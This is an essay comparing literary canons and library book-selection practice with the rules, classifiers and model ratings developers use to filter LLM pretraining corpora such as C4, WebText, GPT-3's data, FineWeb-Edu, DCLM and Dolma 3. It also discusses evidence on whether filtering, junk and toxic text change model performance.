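John Guillory thought both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. His *Cultural Capital* (1993) examined how schools distribute access to reading and writing, and with it the knowledge and language that bring status. As *The Canon* (Paiella, 2017) summarises his argument, nobody encounters the canon as a whole, only particular syllabuses. An author on a syllabus does not represent a social group as a delegate represents voters, so adding black or female authors to a reading list does not redistribute anything to black people or women outside the classroom. In Guillory's account, older lists contain few women mainly because few women had received the education they needed to write.

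The Stanford figures support him. The whole dispute was about what 1,565 students a year read, all of whom had already got into one of the most selective universities in the country.

The scholar Michael Bérubé recalled, in an article carried by Artdaily, that some readers found Guillory dismissive of marginalised groups' wish to see themselves in the canon. King's complaint was of that kind, and it concerned students already in the classroom. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2013) objected that Guillory had ignored Adler and Britannica. Salesmen sold the *Great Books* door to door, so that list reached households outside universities. Neither objection refutes his main point that selectors can choose only from what people have had the means to write.

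### Asheim: selection and censorship

Librarians choose books for everyone in a town, and they have long had to answer the charge that this is censorship. Lester Asheim, an American librarian, gave the profession's standard reply in 1953 in *Not Censorship But Selection*. He described a reader who cannot borrow James Joyce's *Ulysses*. Customs officers may have stopped it, a pressure group may have forced the library to remove it, or the librarian may have decided not to buy it. The reader goes without the book in all three cases, which raises the question of why only the first two should be called censorship.

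Asheim rejected some easy ways to distinguish librarians from censors. A librarian bans a book from only one building, but in many towns the library is the only real source of books. Money and shelf space are limited, but he admitted that librarians would refuse some books even if they cost nothing. He also admitted that librarians and censors use essentially the same standards: the author's sincerity, literary quality, the likely effect on readers, and local custom. These standards are all subjective, and readers tend to find a book sincere and well written when they agree with it.

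Asheim argued that selectors and censors differ in how they apply the standards. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book, judges it as a whole and by its contents, and trusts the reader, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it and will use a single passage or the author's private life to do so. "Four letters have outweighed five hundred pages," Asheim wrote of such cases. Developers who apply a blocklist to web pages use the same method, since they can remove a whole document because of one word.

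The distinction is weak because it rests on motive, which outsiders cannot see and librarians may misjudge in themselves. Morris Ernst and William Seagle, whom Asheim quotes, had already complained that limited funds gave librarians a "plausible excuse" for avoiding objectionable books. In Marjorie Fiske's 1959 study, based on interviews with California librarians, nearly two thirds of those who had a say in choosing books described deciding against one because the book or its author was controversial. Nearly a fifth habitually avoided controversial material. Asheim had said that rejecting a book for fear of complaints is censorship, so by his own test librarians were doing a good deal of it.

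Bixler (1956), in *Censorship and Selection*, proposed looking at results instead, using the collection itself as evidence of whether the librarian had selected or censored. An outsider can check a collection for gaps but can't tell from a gap alone whether a book is missing because someone was afraid of it or because it was out of print.

### Writing the rules down

Written policies make motive matter less. The American Library Association (ALA), the main professional body, adopted its Library Bill of Rights in 1939 and has amended it several times. Under it, libraries should provide material on all points of view, and should not exclude works because of their authors' origin, background or opinions, or remove them because of "partisan or doctrinal disapproval". It has no legal force unless a library's governing board adopts it, and even then its terms have to be interpreted. No library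 can stock every point of view, and a librarian who also cares about accuracy has to decide what to do with a book that promotes quack medicine.

Boards settle such questions, as far as they can, in a selection policy. A typical policy lists criteria, such as published reviews, accuracy, local demand, price, and what the library already holds on a subject. It makes the director responsible for the choices, which staff make from day to day. It also sets out a procedure for reconsidering books. A person who objects to a book fills in a form naming the book, the objection and the remedy they want, and often has to say whether they have read the whole book. Staff or a committee then read the book and compare it with the criteria, usually leaving it on the shelf in the meantime. The director replies in writing, and the person can appeal to the board.

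In 2008 a mother used this procedure at Douglas County Libraries in Colorado. She objected to *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, a picture book by Sarah Brannen in which a young guinea pig's favourite uncle marries another male. She complained that Brannen meant to make gay marriage seem normal and that the subject was unsuitable for small children. The library gave her its policies, and the director, James LaRue, read the book and sent her a long reply, which he also published.

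LaRue agreed with her about the author's purpose. On her second point, he answered that how a book treats its topic, rather than the topic itself, makes it a children's book, and that this was a simple illustrated story about a child's fear of losing her uncle's attention. He added that a library does not endorse the books it holds. He kept the book among the picture books and told her she could appeal to the trustees. Although she didn't get what she wanted, she knew who had decided and why, and she could have contested either the rule or how he applied it.

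### Who uses the procedure

Reconsideration procedures suit a reader with one complaint about one book. In 2024 the ALA recorded 821 attempts to remove or restrict library materials and services, involving 2,452 different titles. That was down from 1,247 attempts and 4,240 titles in 2023, but still far above the average of 273 titles a year between 2001 and 2020.

The ALA attributed 72% of the 2024 attempts to pressure groups and officials (including board members and administrators), 16% to parents and 5% to individual library users. These figures need some care because the ALA campaigns against removals and relies on news stories and librarians' reports, so it misses cases that nobody publicised. The 72% also combines organised campaigners with officials, some of whom have a legal right to make the decision, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the procedure outside groups have taken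 control of.

The Washington Post came closer to measuring that in 2023, when it examined more than 1,000 complaints filed in school districts during the 2021–22 school year. Eleven people had filed 60% of them. Even a complaint that fails obliges staff to read and deliberate, so a few determined people can take up most of the time available for everyone's complaints. Some rule-makers have responded by limiting complaints. Since 2024, Florida has allowed residents without children in a district's schools only one objection a month.

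Officials can also bypass the procedure. In Llano County, Texas, they removed 17 books from the public library after complaints in 2021, and seven library users sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the constitutional right to receive information does not let readers challenge such removals, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In the three states that court covers, readers who object to a removal now have little recourse except local politics.

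### Reasons in advance and a route of appeal

A library board publishes its criteria before anyone objects to a particular book, which makes it harder to invent a reason to suit the case. A reader who disagrees with the librarian can also appeal to someone other than the librarian. Adler published his criteria too, but he and his board applied them, and Gates could only complain to a newspaper. Adler expected the next revision of the *Great Books* at the end of the twenty-first century.

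However, the appeal process mainly serves people who want a book removed or restricted. Readers can suggest a purchase, but a librarian who declines to buy a book seldom has to explain why, and the librarians in Fiske's study had mostly avoided controversy this way.

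## How do filters and quality classifiers decide which texts are good?

Developers express their standards for a training corpus as thresholds in a rule, examples for a classifier or the wording of a prompt, which makes them harder to find than the standards in a public library's selection policy. Developers have tried several kinds of filter since 2019 and now combine them for most large corpora.

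### Rules about form

Many heuristic filters in use today come from two corpora. Google built C4 in 2019 to train its T5 model, and DeepMind built MassiveWeb in 2021 to train its Gopher model. Both teams wrote rules that a program can check without identifying a page's topic.

C4's filter keeps a line only if it has at least five words and ends in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. This removes menus and buttons, as Google intended, but also headings, ingredient lists and much poetry. Other rules discard a whole page, for instance if it has fewer than three sentences or contains a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. The bracket rule made sense for a team that wanted English prose, but it would not have suited the developers of Olmo 3, who repeated the code in their training data about three times.

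C4 also excludes any page that contains a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", which has around 400 English entries. Staff at Shutterstock, a stock photo company, compiled the list to keep such words out of search suggestions. Wrongly blocking a suggestion does little harm, since the user can still type the word in full. In C4, however, a single use of "sex" is enough to remove an article on contraception.

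Gopher's rules judge the page as a whole. These are the main ones:

| Test | A page passes if | Writing that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Length | It has 50 to 100,000 words | Short poems, notices |
| Word length | Its words average 3 to 10 characters | Lists of chemical names |
| Symbols | It has at most one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words | Posts full of hashtags |
| Letters | At least 80% of its words contain a letter | Tables of figures |
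| Bullet points | At most 90% of its lines start with one | Checklists |
| Repetition | At most 30% of its lines are duplicates, with similar limits on phrases | Song lyrics, litanies |
| Common words | It contains at least two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" | Pages in other languages |

Together, the rules favor continuous English prose of moderate length, roughly what a news site or an encyclopedia publishes. They remove a lot of junk, but they also remove a page of statistics if it fails the same test as a page of spam.

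Ettinger and colleagues report how much each group of rules removed from the Olmo 3 web data. Length limits took out 40% of all documents, limits on symbols 22% and limits on repetition 13%. The English filter removed only 2.4%. These figures depend on the order of the steps, because a page that fails one test never reaches the next. The English filter ran late because it was slow, and by then most pages in other languages had probably failed some other rule.

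Developers used to set such thresholds mainly by looking at samples. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), from the company Hugging Face, describes a more systematic method. The team took two versions of one Common Crawl snapshot, deduplicated in different ways, and treated one as high quality and the other as low. It calculated more than 50 statistics for both, selected those that differed, and set each threshold where low-quality pages outnumbered the others. One resulting rule, a milder version of C4's punctuation test, removes pages on which fewer than about 12% of lines end in punctuation. This method makes the thresholds less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide which version is better.

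The old rules are still widely used. In *FLUX* (2026), a standard set of them, including Gopher's tests and C4's blocklist, removed 44.8% of the text. The paper argues that judging whole documents throws away good passages on messy pages, and it proposes cleaning pages line by line.

Filters can remove a much larger share of specialist writing than that. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the American company sorted web pages by subject and gave each subject its own filtering rules. When the team ran the usual MassiveWeb rules over the mathematics, code and science pages it had decided to keep, it found that those rules would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each group, or about 1.8 trillion in all. Meituan's team had run into the same problem with pages full of formulas.

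### Votes on Reddit

OpenAI used people's votes instead of rules to choose training texts for its 2019 model, GPT-2. Users of the discussion site Reddit post links and vote them up or down, and a post's karma is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. According to the definition that *AboutMe* (2024) quotes, OpenAI collected the pages behind all outbound links with at least 3 karma. It called the result WebText. Later accounts usually describe the threshold as three upvotes.

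OpenAI treated Reddit votes as a sign that people had found a link interesting, educational or just funny. Those are different qualities, and people also vote for a headline without opening the page. The method excluded any page that nobody had posted on Reddit, however good it was.

OpenAI did not release WebText, but others rebuilt it using the same method. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, found that 1% of the 311,000 web domains in this replica supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, at 1.5% each. The Reddit users whose votes counted were not typical readers either. As of 2016, 71% of the site's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

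### GPT-3 and likeness to a reference set

Pages linked from Reddit did not contain enough text to train GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020. So the company turned to Common Crawl and built a classifier to find pages that resembled the texts it already trusted. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes the procedure in an appendix.

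OpenAI gave the classifier WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as positive examples, and unfiltered Common Crawl pages as negative ones. A program converted each document into word counts, discarding word order. The classifier, a simple statistical model called a logistic regression, learned a weight for each word based on how strongly that word indicated one group or the other. To score a new page, it adds up the weights of the page's words and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

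The negative examples were a sample of the web, and some of them must have been excellent. So the score measures how much more typical a page's vocabulary is of the reference set than of the web at large, which doesn't show whether the page is good.

Most developers would have set a cutoff at this point. OpenAI drew a random number for each document and kept the document if that number was greater than 1 minus its score. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9, which mostly yields values close to zero and occasionally a large one. In NumPy, the software whose function the appendix names, the draws start at zero, and the chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)⁻⁹. For a document with score s, x is 1 − s, so its chance of being kept is

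(1 + 1 − s)⁻⁹ = (2 − s)⁻⁹.

| Score | Calculation | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0⁻⁹ | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.1⁻⁹ | 42% |
| 0.7 | 1.3⁻⁹ | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.5⁻⁹ | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.7⁻⁹ | 0.8% |
| 0.0 | 2.0⁻⁹ | 0.2% |

If the Pareto distribution started at 1, as textbook versions usually do, every draw would exceed 1 − s for any score s above zero, and the filter would keep practically everything.

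Under OpenAI's rule, a page that scores 0.9 is about 50 times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.3. But the makeup of the corpus also depends on how many pages there are at each score. If a crawl held 10,000 pages at 0.3 and 100 at 0.9, the rule would keep about 84 of the first and 42 of the second, so most of the kept pages would still be low-scoring. OpenAI wanted to include some documents unlike its reference set, and it set the rule's parameter to 9 so that the distribution of scores among the kept pages would match that of WebText.

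*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes the parameter as controlling how permissive the filter is. EleutherAI, a research collective, used the same rule with a parameter of 3 when it filtered web pages for *The Pile* (2021). This kept 24% of the pages, whereas a parameter of 9 would have kept 6%. A page scoring 0.3 has a 20% chance of being kept when the parameter is 3, compared with 0.8% when it is 9. EleutherAI chose 3 because it yielded the amount of text the project needed.

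Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's classifier to see which texts it scores highly. They ran it on 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. They also found that pieces from schools in richer areas scored higher. The classifier would have learned its preference for politics over food from its positive examples, where national news was prominent, without anyone at OpenAI having to choose it.

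### Wikipedia-likeness and the rules measure different things

Evidence from the Allen Institute for AI suggests that the rules and the classifiers don't measure a single underlying quality. If they did, pages that pass the rules should also look more like the reference set. While building the first version of its Dolma corpus, released in 2023, the institute had web text that an existing tool had sorted by likeness to Wikipedia, based on how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia could predict each page. *Dolma* (2024) reports that 21.9% of the text was in the high group, 28.5% in the medium and 49.6% in the low. Applying the Gopher and C4 rules left these proportions unchanged, which surprised the team.

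The institute used only rules for that corpus, citing arguments against classifiers from the teams behind Gopher and another model, Falcon. Falcon's developers feared that classifiers would add further biases to the model. But by the time of Olmo 3, in 2025, the institute was running a classifier over all of its web text.

### A language model's rating

FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face released in 2024, comes closer to having a written standard. The team wrote a prompt telling Llama 3, a large language model from Meta, to rate pages for educational value from 0 to 5, adding one point at a time. A page earns the first point if it offers basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. It earns the third if it suits educational use and introduces concepts from school curricula, and the fifth if it is outstanding for teaching at primary or grade school level.

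Llama 3 rated roughly 450,000 pages. Running such a large model over the whole web would have cost too much, so the team trained a small classifier to predict its ratings and used it to score the rest. Pages that scored at least 3 went into FineWeb-Edu, which has about 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens.

The team emphasized schoolchildren so that research abstracts would not get the highest scores. Because the team stated this choice plainly, others can dispute it. An excellent court judgment or comic novel may teach nothing on a school curriculum. Other developers have interpreted the scores slightly differently. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier Olmo model, describes the same scale as measuring "adherence to academic topics and polished content" and does not mention schools.

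*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, also used the prompt, to test a way of extending a large model's ratings to more documents that takes less computation. The program groups similar documents and has the model rate a random sample from each group. It keeps the whole group if nearly all the sampled documents are rated good, discards it if nearly all are rated bad, and otherwise splits the group and repeats the process. The method can therefore keep or discard a page based on the ratings of similar pages, without any model having rated the page itself.

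### Helpful answers as the standard

*DataComp-LM* (2024), or DCLM, compared several kinds of filter by training a model on the output of each. A fastText classifier worked best. It is a small program that, much like OpenAI's, scores texts by their words and short runs of words. DCLM also compared reference sets, including Wikipedia alone and a mixture of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages that approximated OpenAI's, but settled on two newer sources.

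DCLM's classifier learned what a good page looks like from two sets of examples. One was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written by other language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4. The other was a set of highly rated answers from the Reddit forum ELI5. The classifier scored each page by whether it was more like these examples or like a random sample of web text that had passed the rule-based filters, and the top-scoring tenth of pages were kept. Reddit users' votes therefore still influenced which pages were selected, as did GPT-4's writing.

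Changing the reference set also changed which pages score well. OpenAI's classifier gave high scores to pages whose words were typical of encyclopedias, books and popular links, while DCLM's gives them to pages whose words are typical of someone answering a question. A diary or a set of meeting minutes might score poorly on both. DCLM adopted the new examples because models trained on the resulting text got better test scores. That is a reason to use them, but it is unclear from the scores which qualities of the writing were responsible.

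### Grading by topic in Dolma 3

Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, adds chatbot conversations to DCLM's two sources, but it differs mainly in how it applies the scores. A single cutoff for the whole web favours subjects that people tend to write about in an explanatory way, so filtering for quality also changes the mix of topics. *Organize the Web* (2025) documents such shifts, and Ettinger and colleagues sorted Dolma 3's pages into that paper's 24 topics.

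The Olmo team discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of pages within each topic, so the cutoff score differs by topic. If fashion pages generally score lower than software pages, a fashion page can be kept with a score that would exclude a software page. When Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated the pipeline in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, they therefore had to identify each page's topic before looking up its cutoff.

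This is grading on a curve, so two fifths of the pages on a topic fail even if all of them are good, and better-ranked pages can enter even if all of them are poor. The team decided separately how much text to take from each topic, which limits both problems, but whether a page passes still depends on how it compares with others on its topic.

The scheme also depends on getting the topic right, because a local history labelled as travel is compared with travel writing. The program that assigns topics matched the reference labels for only about 76% of test pages. It did best on food and worst on history and geography, where it found 57% of the pages it should have.

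### A handwritten prompt and a search for rules in Beam

Reflection AI combined most of these methods for Beam, which it released in November 2026. For each subject, the company wrote a prompt and had a language model score a few thousand sample pages from 0 to 4. A program then tried out large numbers of simple rules and calculated an efficiency for each:

efficiency = (average score after the rule − average score before) ÷ share of text removed

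Suppose one rule raises the average from 2.0 to 2.2 by removing 40% of the text, and another raises it from 2.0 to 2.1 by removing 10%. Their efficiencies are 0.5 and 1.0, so the second rule raises the average more for the amount of text it removes. Staff looked at what the leading rules would remove and keep, then chose one, sometimes passing over the top-ranked candidate or adjusting the chosen rule's threshold. They then repeated the search on the remaining text.

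The resulting rules removed a much larger share of general writing than of specialist writing, cutting 68% of the tokens in ordinary English pages but 15% of those in science pages. A quality classifier then cut the English pages by another 55% and the science pages by 32%, but there was no classifier for mathematics.

Reflection AI first considered using the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, and tested them on a small set of pages that its staff had picked as clearly good or clearly bad. Given one page of each kind, DCLM's classifier ranked the good one higher about 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's 52%, where chance would give 50%. Reflection AI's own classifier scored 91%. The test somewhat favoured this classifier, because the staff had deliberately chosen awkward cases and the classifier had learned from a model that they had adjusted to share their judgements. Still, two of the best-known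 quality filters disagreed badly with what another developer's staff considered obvious. On a separate set of about 100 pages that a language model had ranked from best to worst, DCLM's ordering had a correlation of 0.017 with the model's, which is practically none.

Well-written pages on taboo subjects were among the awkward cases. Librarians argued for decades over such books, and somebody at Reflection AI had to mark each of these pages as good or bad before the test could begin.

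### The reference set as an unstated canon

OpenAI treated a small body of texts as exemplary and judged the rest of the web against it, so GPT-3's reference set served partly as a canon. The company also gave most of those texts extra weight in training. It trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia 3.4 times over and on an enlarged WebText 2.9 times, but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl pages. A Wikipedia token therefore counted nearly eight times as much as a token from the filtered Common Crawl.

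Unlike Athanasius and Adler, who published their lists, OpenAI did not name its books or say where they came from. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the GPT-3 paper gives Wikipedia as an example of "high-quality" text without defining the term. They argue that any such choice rests on a language ideology, a set of mostly unspoken beliefs about which language is proper, and that no corpus can suit every purpose. Barbara Herrnstein Smith had earlier made a similar argument about Milton.

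A developer could fairly object to the word "canon" because a reference set is only a tool and, unlike a gospel, can be replaced. OpenAI called WebText a "proxy" for good documents, and DCLM dropped Wikipedia when something else worked better. But the owner of a rejected page is still competing against a set of reference texts that nobody has defended on its merits.

Eusebius treated style as evidence of who had written a book, whereas a likeness classifier judges a page by style alone. It has no information about who wrote the page, so a skilful imitation of an encyclopedia scores as well as the real thing. Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with ratings of news sites' factual accuracy and with literary prizes, and found that they did not match either. FineWeb-Edu's prompt does cover content, but it covers usefulness in teaching rather than truth.

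Use is still a criterion for choosing texts, but in a weaker form. Church leaders looked for texts that had been read widely and for a long time, while WebText included pages linked from Reddit posts with a net score of at least three, even though the voters might not have read the pages.

Few builders of large corpora apply a real test of origin. One exception is the Common Pile, which Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, assembled from 30 sources. They explicitly require each text to be in the public domain or carry a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They exclude texts whose licences forbid commercial use or altered versions, and explain why they left out particular sources.

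The team's main difficulty was that people often repost copyrighted works with false open licences, a practice known as licence laundering, so it accepted only sources where it was confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. It checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand, and dropped a well-known index of research papers and a collection of YouTube transcripts. It also avoided text written by language models trained on unlicensed work, because nobody has established whether such text can carry an open licence. That rule would exclude most of OpenHermes, which supplies half of DCLM's examples of good writing.

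## Does filtering for quality make models better?

Developers mostly defend their filters by pointing to model performance. DCLM's developers, for example, chose a reference set based on test scores. The strength of this defence depends on how much computing power a developer can afford and which tests it uses.

### Filtering on a limited budget

The computation needed for training grows with the amount of text and the size of the model, which developers measure in parameters, its adjustable internal settings. The usual estimate is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A developer with a hundred trillion tokens to choose from and enough computing power to train on one trillion must leave out 99% of them, so every junk page included takes the place of a better one.

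*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, compared ways of choosing text by training more than 500 models, each using between 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations. The best method kept web pages that resembled questions from ten standard benchmarks. Models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much computing to reach the same scores on those benchmarks, and models trained on DCLM's filtered corpus needed 2.1 times as much.

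The best filter also became looser as the compute budget grew. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ operations, and the top 30% at 10²³, though the 30% figure is an extrapolation beyond the largest models trained. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), another Apple study, also varied the share kept and found no clear trend after allowing for noise in the scores.

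### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues asked which text produces the best model when computing power is not a constraint. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on their 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on each of its five filtered versions, which ranged from the English filter alone to the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline. They repeated the text many times during training. They scored each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it was not trained on, averaged over C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written texts.

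The smallest model did worse when trained on the raw sample than on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the sample. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better with the raw sample than with any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw sample had the lowest loss of all.

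This is surprising because the test, if anything, favoured the filtered datasets. C4 and FineWeb-Edu are filtered English text, while nearly three quarters of the raw sample fails the English filter.

The raw sample still won after the team enlarged the DCLM version from about 14 million tokens to 100 million, so the smaller version's size doesn't fully explain its loss. Scarcity is part of the explanation, though, because a strict filter leaves little text and a long training run has to repeat it many times. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues expect heavily filtered corpora to become too small in practice as compute budgets grow. The no-filter result therefore applies to developers who are short of text, while filtering saves computation for those who are short of computing power.

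### Does junk do harm?

Mohri and colleagues tested how much junk a model could tolerate by adding two kinds to a sample of training text, random strings of letters and extra web pages with their words shuffled. Small models got worse. At 330 million parameters, models trained with the shuffled pages eventually did better than those trained on the sample alone, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as sample text, and the team expected that model to catch up too. Shuffled pages still show which words tend to occur together, and a large enough model can apparently learn this without reproducing the shuffled order.

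False statements are probably more dangerous than noise. The team expects a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if the claim appears often enough in its training data. To see how common such errors are, the team searched Common Crawl for pages matching exam questions in world religions, astronomy, biology and medical genetics, and had a language model judge them. Pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. However, these subjects have rare keywords and fairly settled answers, and the ratio could be much worse for vaccines or elections.

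Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, found that training on junk posts did lasting harm to models. They further trained four finished models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on Twitter posts. They counted short, very popular posts as junk and compared the effect of training on them with that of training on long posts that nobody had liked or shared. On science questions that called for step-by-step reasoning, one model scored 72.1 after training on the long posts and 57.2 after training on the junk. Further training on clean text and instructions repaired only part of the damage.

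They also tried defining junk by content, such as clickbait and exaggerated claims. By that definition, the same model scored 76.6 when none of the posts were junk and 77.6 when 80% were. Its score fell only when all the posts were junk, to 67.7. The two studies are compatible if junk does the most harm when it is concentrated and comes at the end of training, which would make it a bigger concern in midtraining and fine-tuning than in pretraining.

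### The projection to 10³⁰ operations

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the 240 trillion in the Common Crawl collection it came from. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, but compared raw text only with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules. For a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text began to give better results than filtered text after about one pass through the smallest sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample and ten through the largest. The training needed grew faster than the sample, although larger models needed fewer passes.

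They extend these trends to the full collection and estimate that raw Common Crawl would overtake its RefinedWeb version at around 10³⁰ operations. They estimate that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one two-thousandth of that, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

The estimate assumes either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the text. By the six-operations rule, the first assumption implies training a model of about 17 trillion parameters on all of Common Crawl about 40 times, and the second implies a model of about 170 trillion parameters. The estimate also extrapolates a trend to 24,000 times the largest sample tested.

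The team states other limits of its study. It used one standard type of model, gave no source extra weight and did no fine-tuning. Small samples contain fewer duplicates than the whole archive, and the pages date from before 2023, when the web held little AI-written text. The team expects filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the bottleneck. By its own figures, that is the case for every developer today that could train on the whole of Common Crawl.

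### Better scores without a closer likeness

Developers usually assume that a quality classifier helps by finding pages like those in its reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters and several reference sets. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on school science questions. But as filtering became stricter, the models usually got better at predicting the reference texts only up to a point, then got worse. With two of the sets, the strictest filters left the model worse at predicting the reference texts than no filtering did.

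Both results follow from the way a classifier weighs the reference set against the web. Ideally, a page's score depends on the share of each that its kind makes up:

score = share of reference set ÷ (share of reference set + share of web)

Suppose one kind of page makes up 4% of the reference set and 4% of the web, and another makes up 2% of the reference set but only 0.5% of the web. The first kind scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.8. A strict filter keeps the second kind and drops the first, although the first is twice as common among the texts the developer called good. The model then gets worse at predicting the first kind.

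Test scores can still rise, because the part of the reference set that looks like ordinary web text is also the part least like the benchmarks. When the team divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score, stricter filtering made models steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The team concluded that classifiers help mainly by removing bad text.

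The study also reports that training on filtered web text beat training directly on a large reference set, by 53.8% to 50.1%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reference set was itself the top fifth of the web text, as ranked by an earlier classifier. The experiment therefore compared a strict selection of web pages with a loose one, and included no large body of hand-picked writing.

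These results don't contradict the no-filter experiments. The Apple team always kept enough text to avoid repetition, so its filters never ran short.

### Toxic text

Filters for toxic text, unlike quality filters, are meant to stop models from producing insults, threats and obscenity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text, then fine-tuned them for each test. Removing the most toxic 39% of C4 made models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at recognising it, which matters if a website wants to use the model as a moderator. Scores on general question answering fell by 2.7%, perhaps partly because the models had less text to learn from.

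A quality classifier that removed 9% of C4 raised question-answering scores by 2.5%, but models trained on quality-filtered text also produced more toxic output. Books may help explain why quality and toxicity go together, since in The Pile they had high predicted quality but also the most profanity and sexual content. Leaving books out of the training data reduced toxic output by about 6% and question-answering scores by 2.7%.

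Developers today usually correct a model after pretraining, so the toxicity of the uncorrected model matters less than it used to. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretraining on toxic text makes that correction easier. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Then they applied several corrections and scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

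| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A request in the prompt to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

In steering, researchers find the internal activity that accompanies toxic text and push the model away from that activity as it writes. Li and colleagues think steering works less well on a model trained on little toxic text, because the model has no distinct internal representation of toxicity. When they trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the internal activity of two models, accuracy was higher for the model whose training data included 4chan, though only by about one percentage point on average.

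The benefit of including 4chan text depends on how the model is later corrected. It is large with steering and small with ordinary fine-tuning, and without any correction the model is more toxic. Even with steering, toxicity rose again when the share of 4chan text exceeded 10%, and the best share for a much larger model is unknown. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) accepts that toxic text can help but still describes a use for filters, because strict ones can keep a model from learning chosen technical subjects.

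### What novels did to Norwegian models

In late 2023, Norwegian publishers' organisations demanded compensation for any use of their works in training. The government asked the National Library to find out how much the works contributed to a model's performance. For the resulting paper, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without the publishers' books and newspapers, and tested them on 28 tasks grouped into nine skills.

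Adding the books and newspapers raised the total score by 6.7%. That figure somewhat overstates their effect, because the team also added more foreign-language text to keep the languages in proportion. When the team started from Mistral 7B, a model trained mostly on English, the gain shrank to about 0.6%. The team suggests that the extra text had less to add to a model that was already trained, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data already included similar material.

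The team then took the model trained without the publishers' works and trained it further on one kind of text at a time. Newspapers raised its total by 6.4% and nonfiction books by 3.2%, but fiction lowered it by 1.4%. A developer who saw only these totals might reasonably leave fiction out.

The scores for separate skills are less clear. Fiction improved four of the nine: sentiment analysis, commonsense reasoning, Norwegian language, and variation and readability. Its 7.8% gain in variation and readability was the largest from any kind of added text. Fiction lowered the other five, but so did every other kind of added text for two of them, reading comprehension and summarisation. Fiction would have raised the total score if summarisation and translation had been left out. Newspapers did best on Norwegian language, which includes a test of comma placement. None of the 28 tasks tested whether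 a model could write a story or follow a plot.

de la Rosa and colleagues call for tests of that kind. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, say the study leaves open what fiction contributes to a model's ability to interpret culture.

### At what budget, and on whose benchmark?

A developer training a model with 10²² operations has good reason to discard most of Common Crawl to improve performance. That reason weakens if computing grows faster than the supply of text, and it may eventually disappear for filtering rules as broad as RefinedWeb's. These experiments compare large classes of text, so they cannot show that any particular page made a model worse.

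The choice of benchmark matters at every budget. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, selecting text for the ten standard benchmarks produced the best scores on them but weaker abilities elsewhere. Selecting for 39 other benchmarks produced a broader model that remained competitive on the original ten. Nait Saada and colleagues likewise found no reference set that was best for every task. A developer who says that a filter improves performance should name the tests used, and someone whose writing the filter removes can fairly ask the developer to justify that choice.

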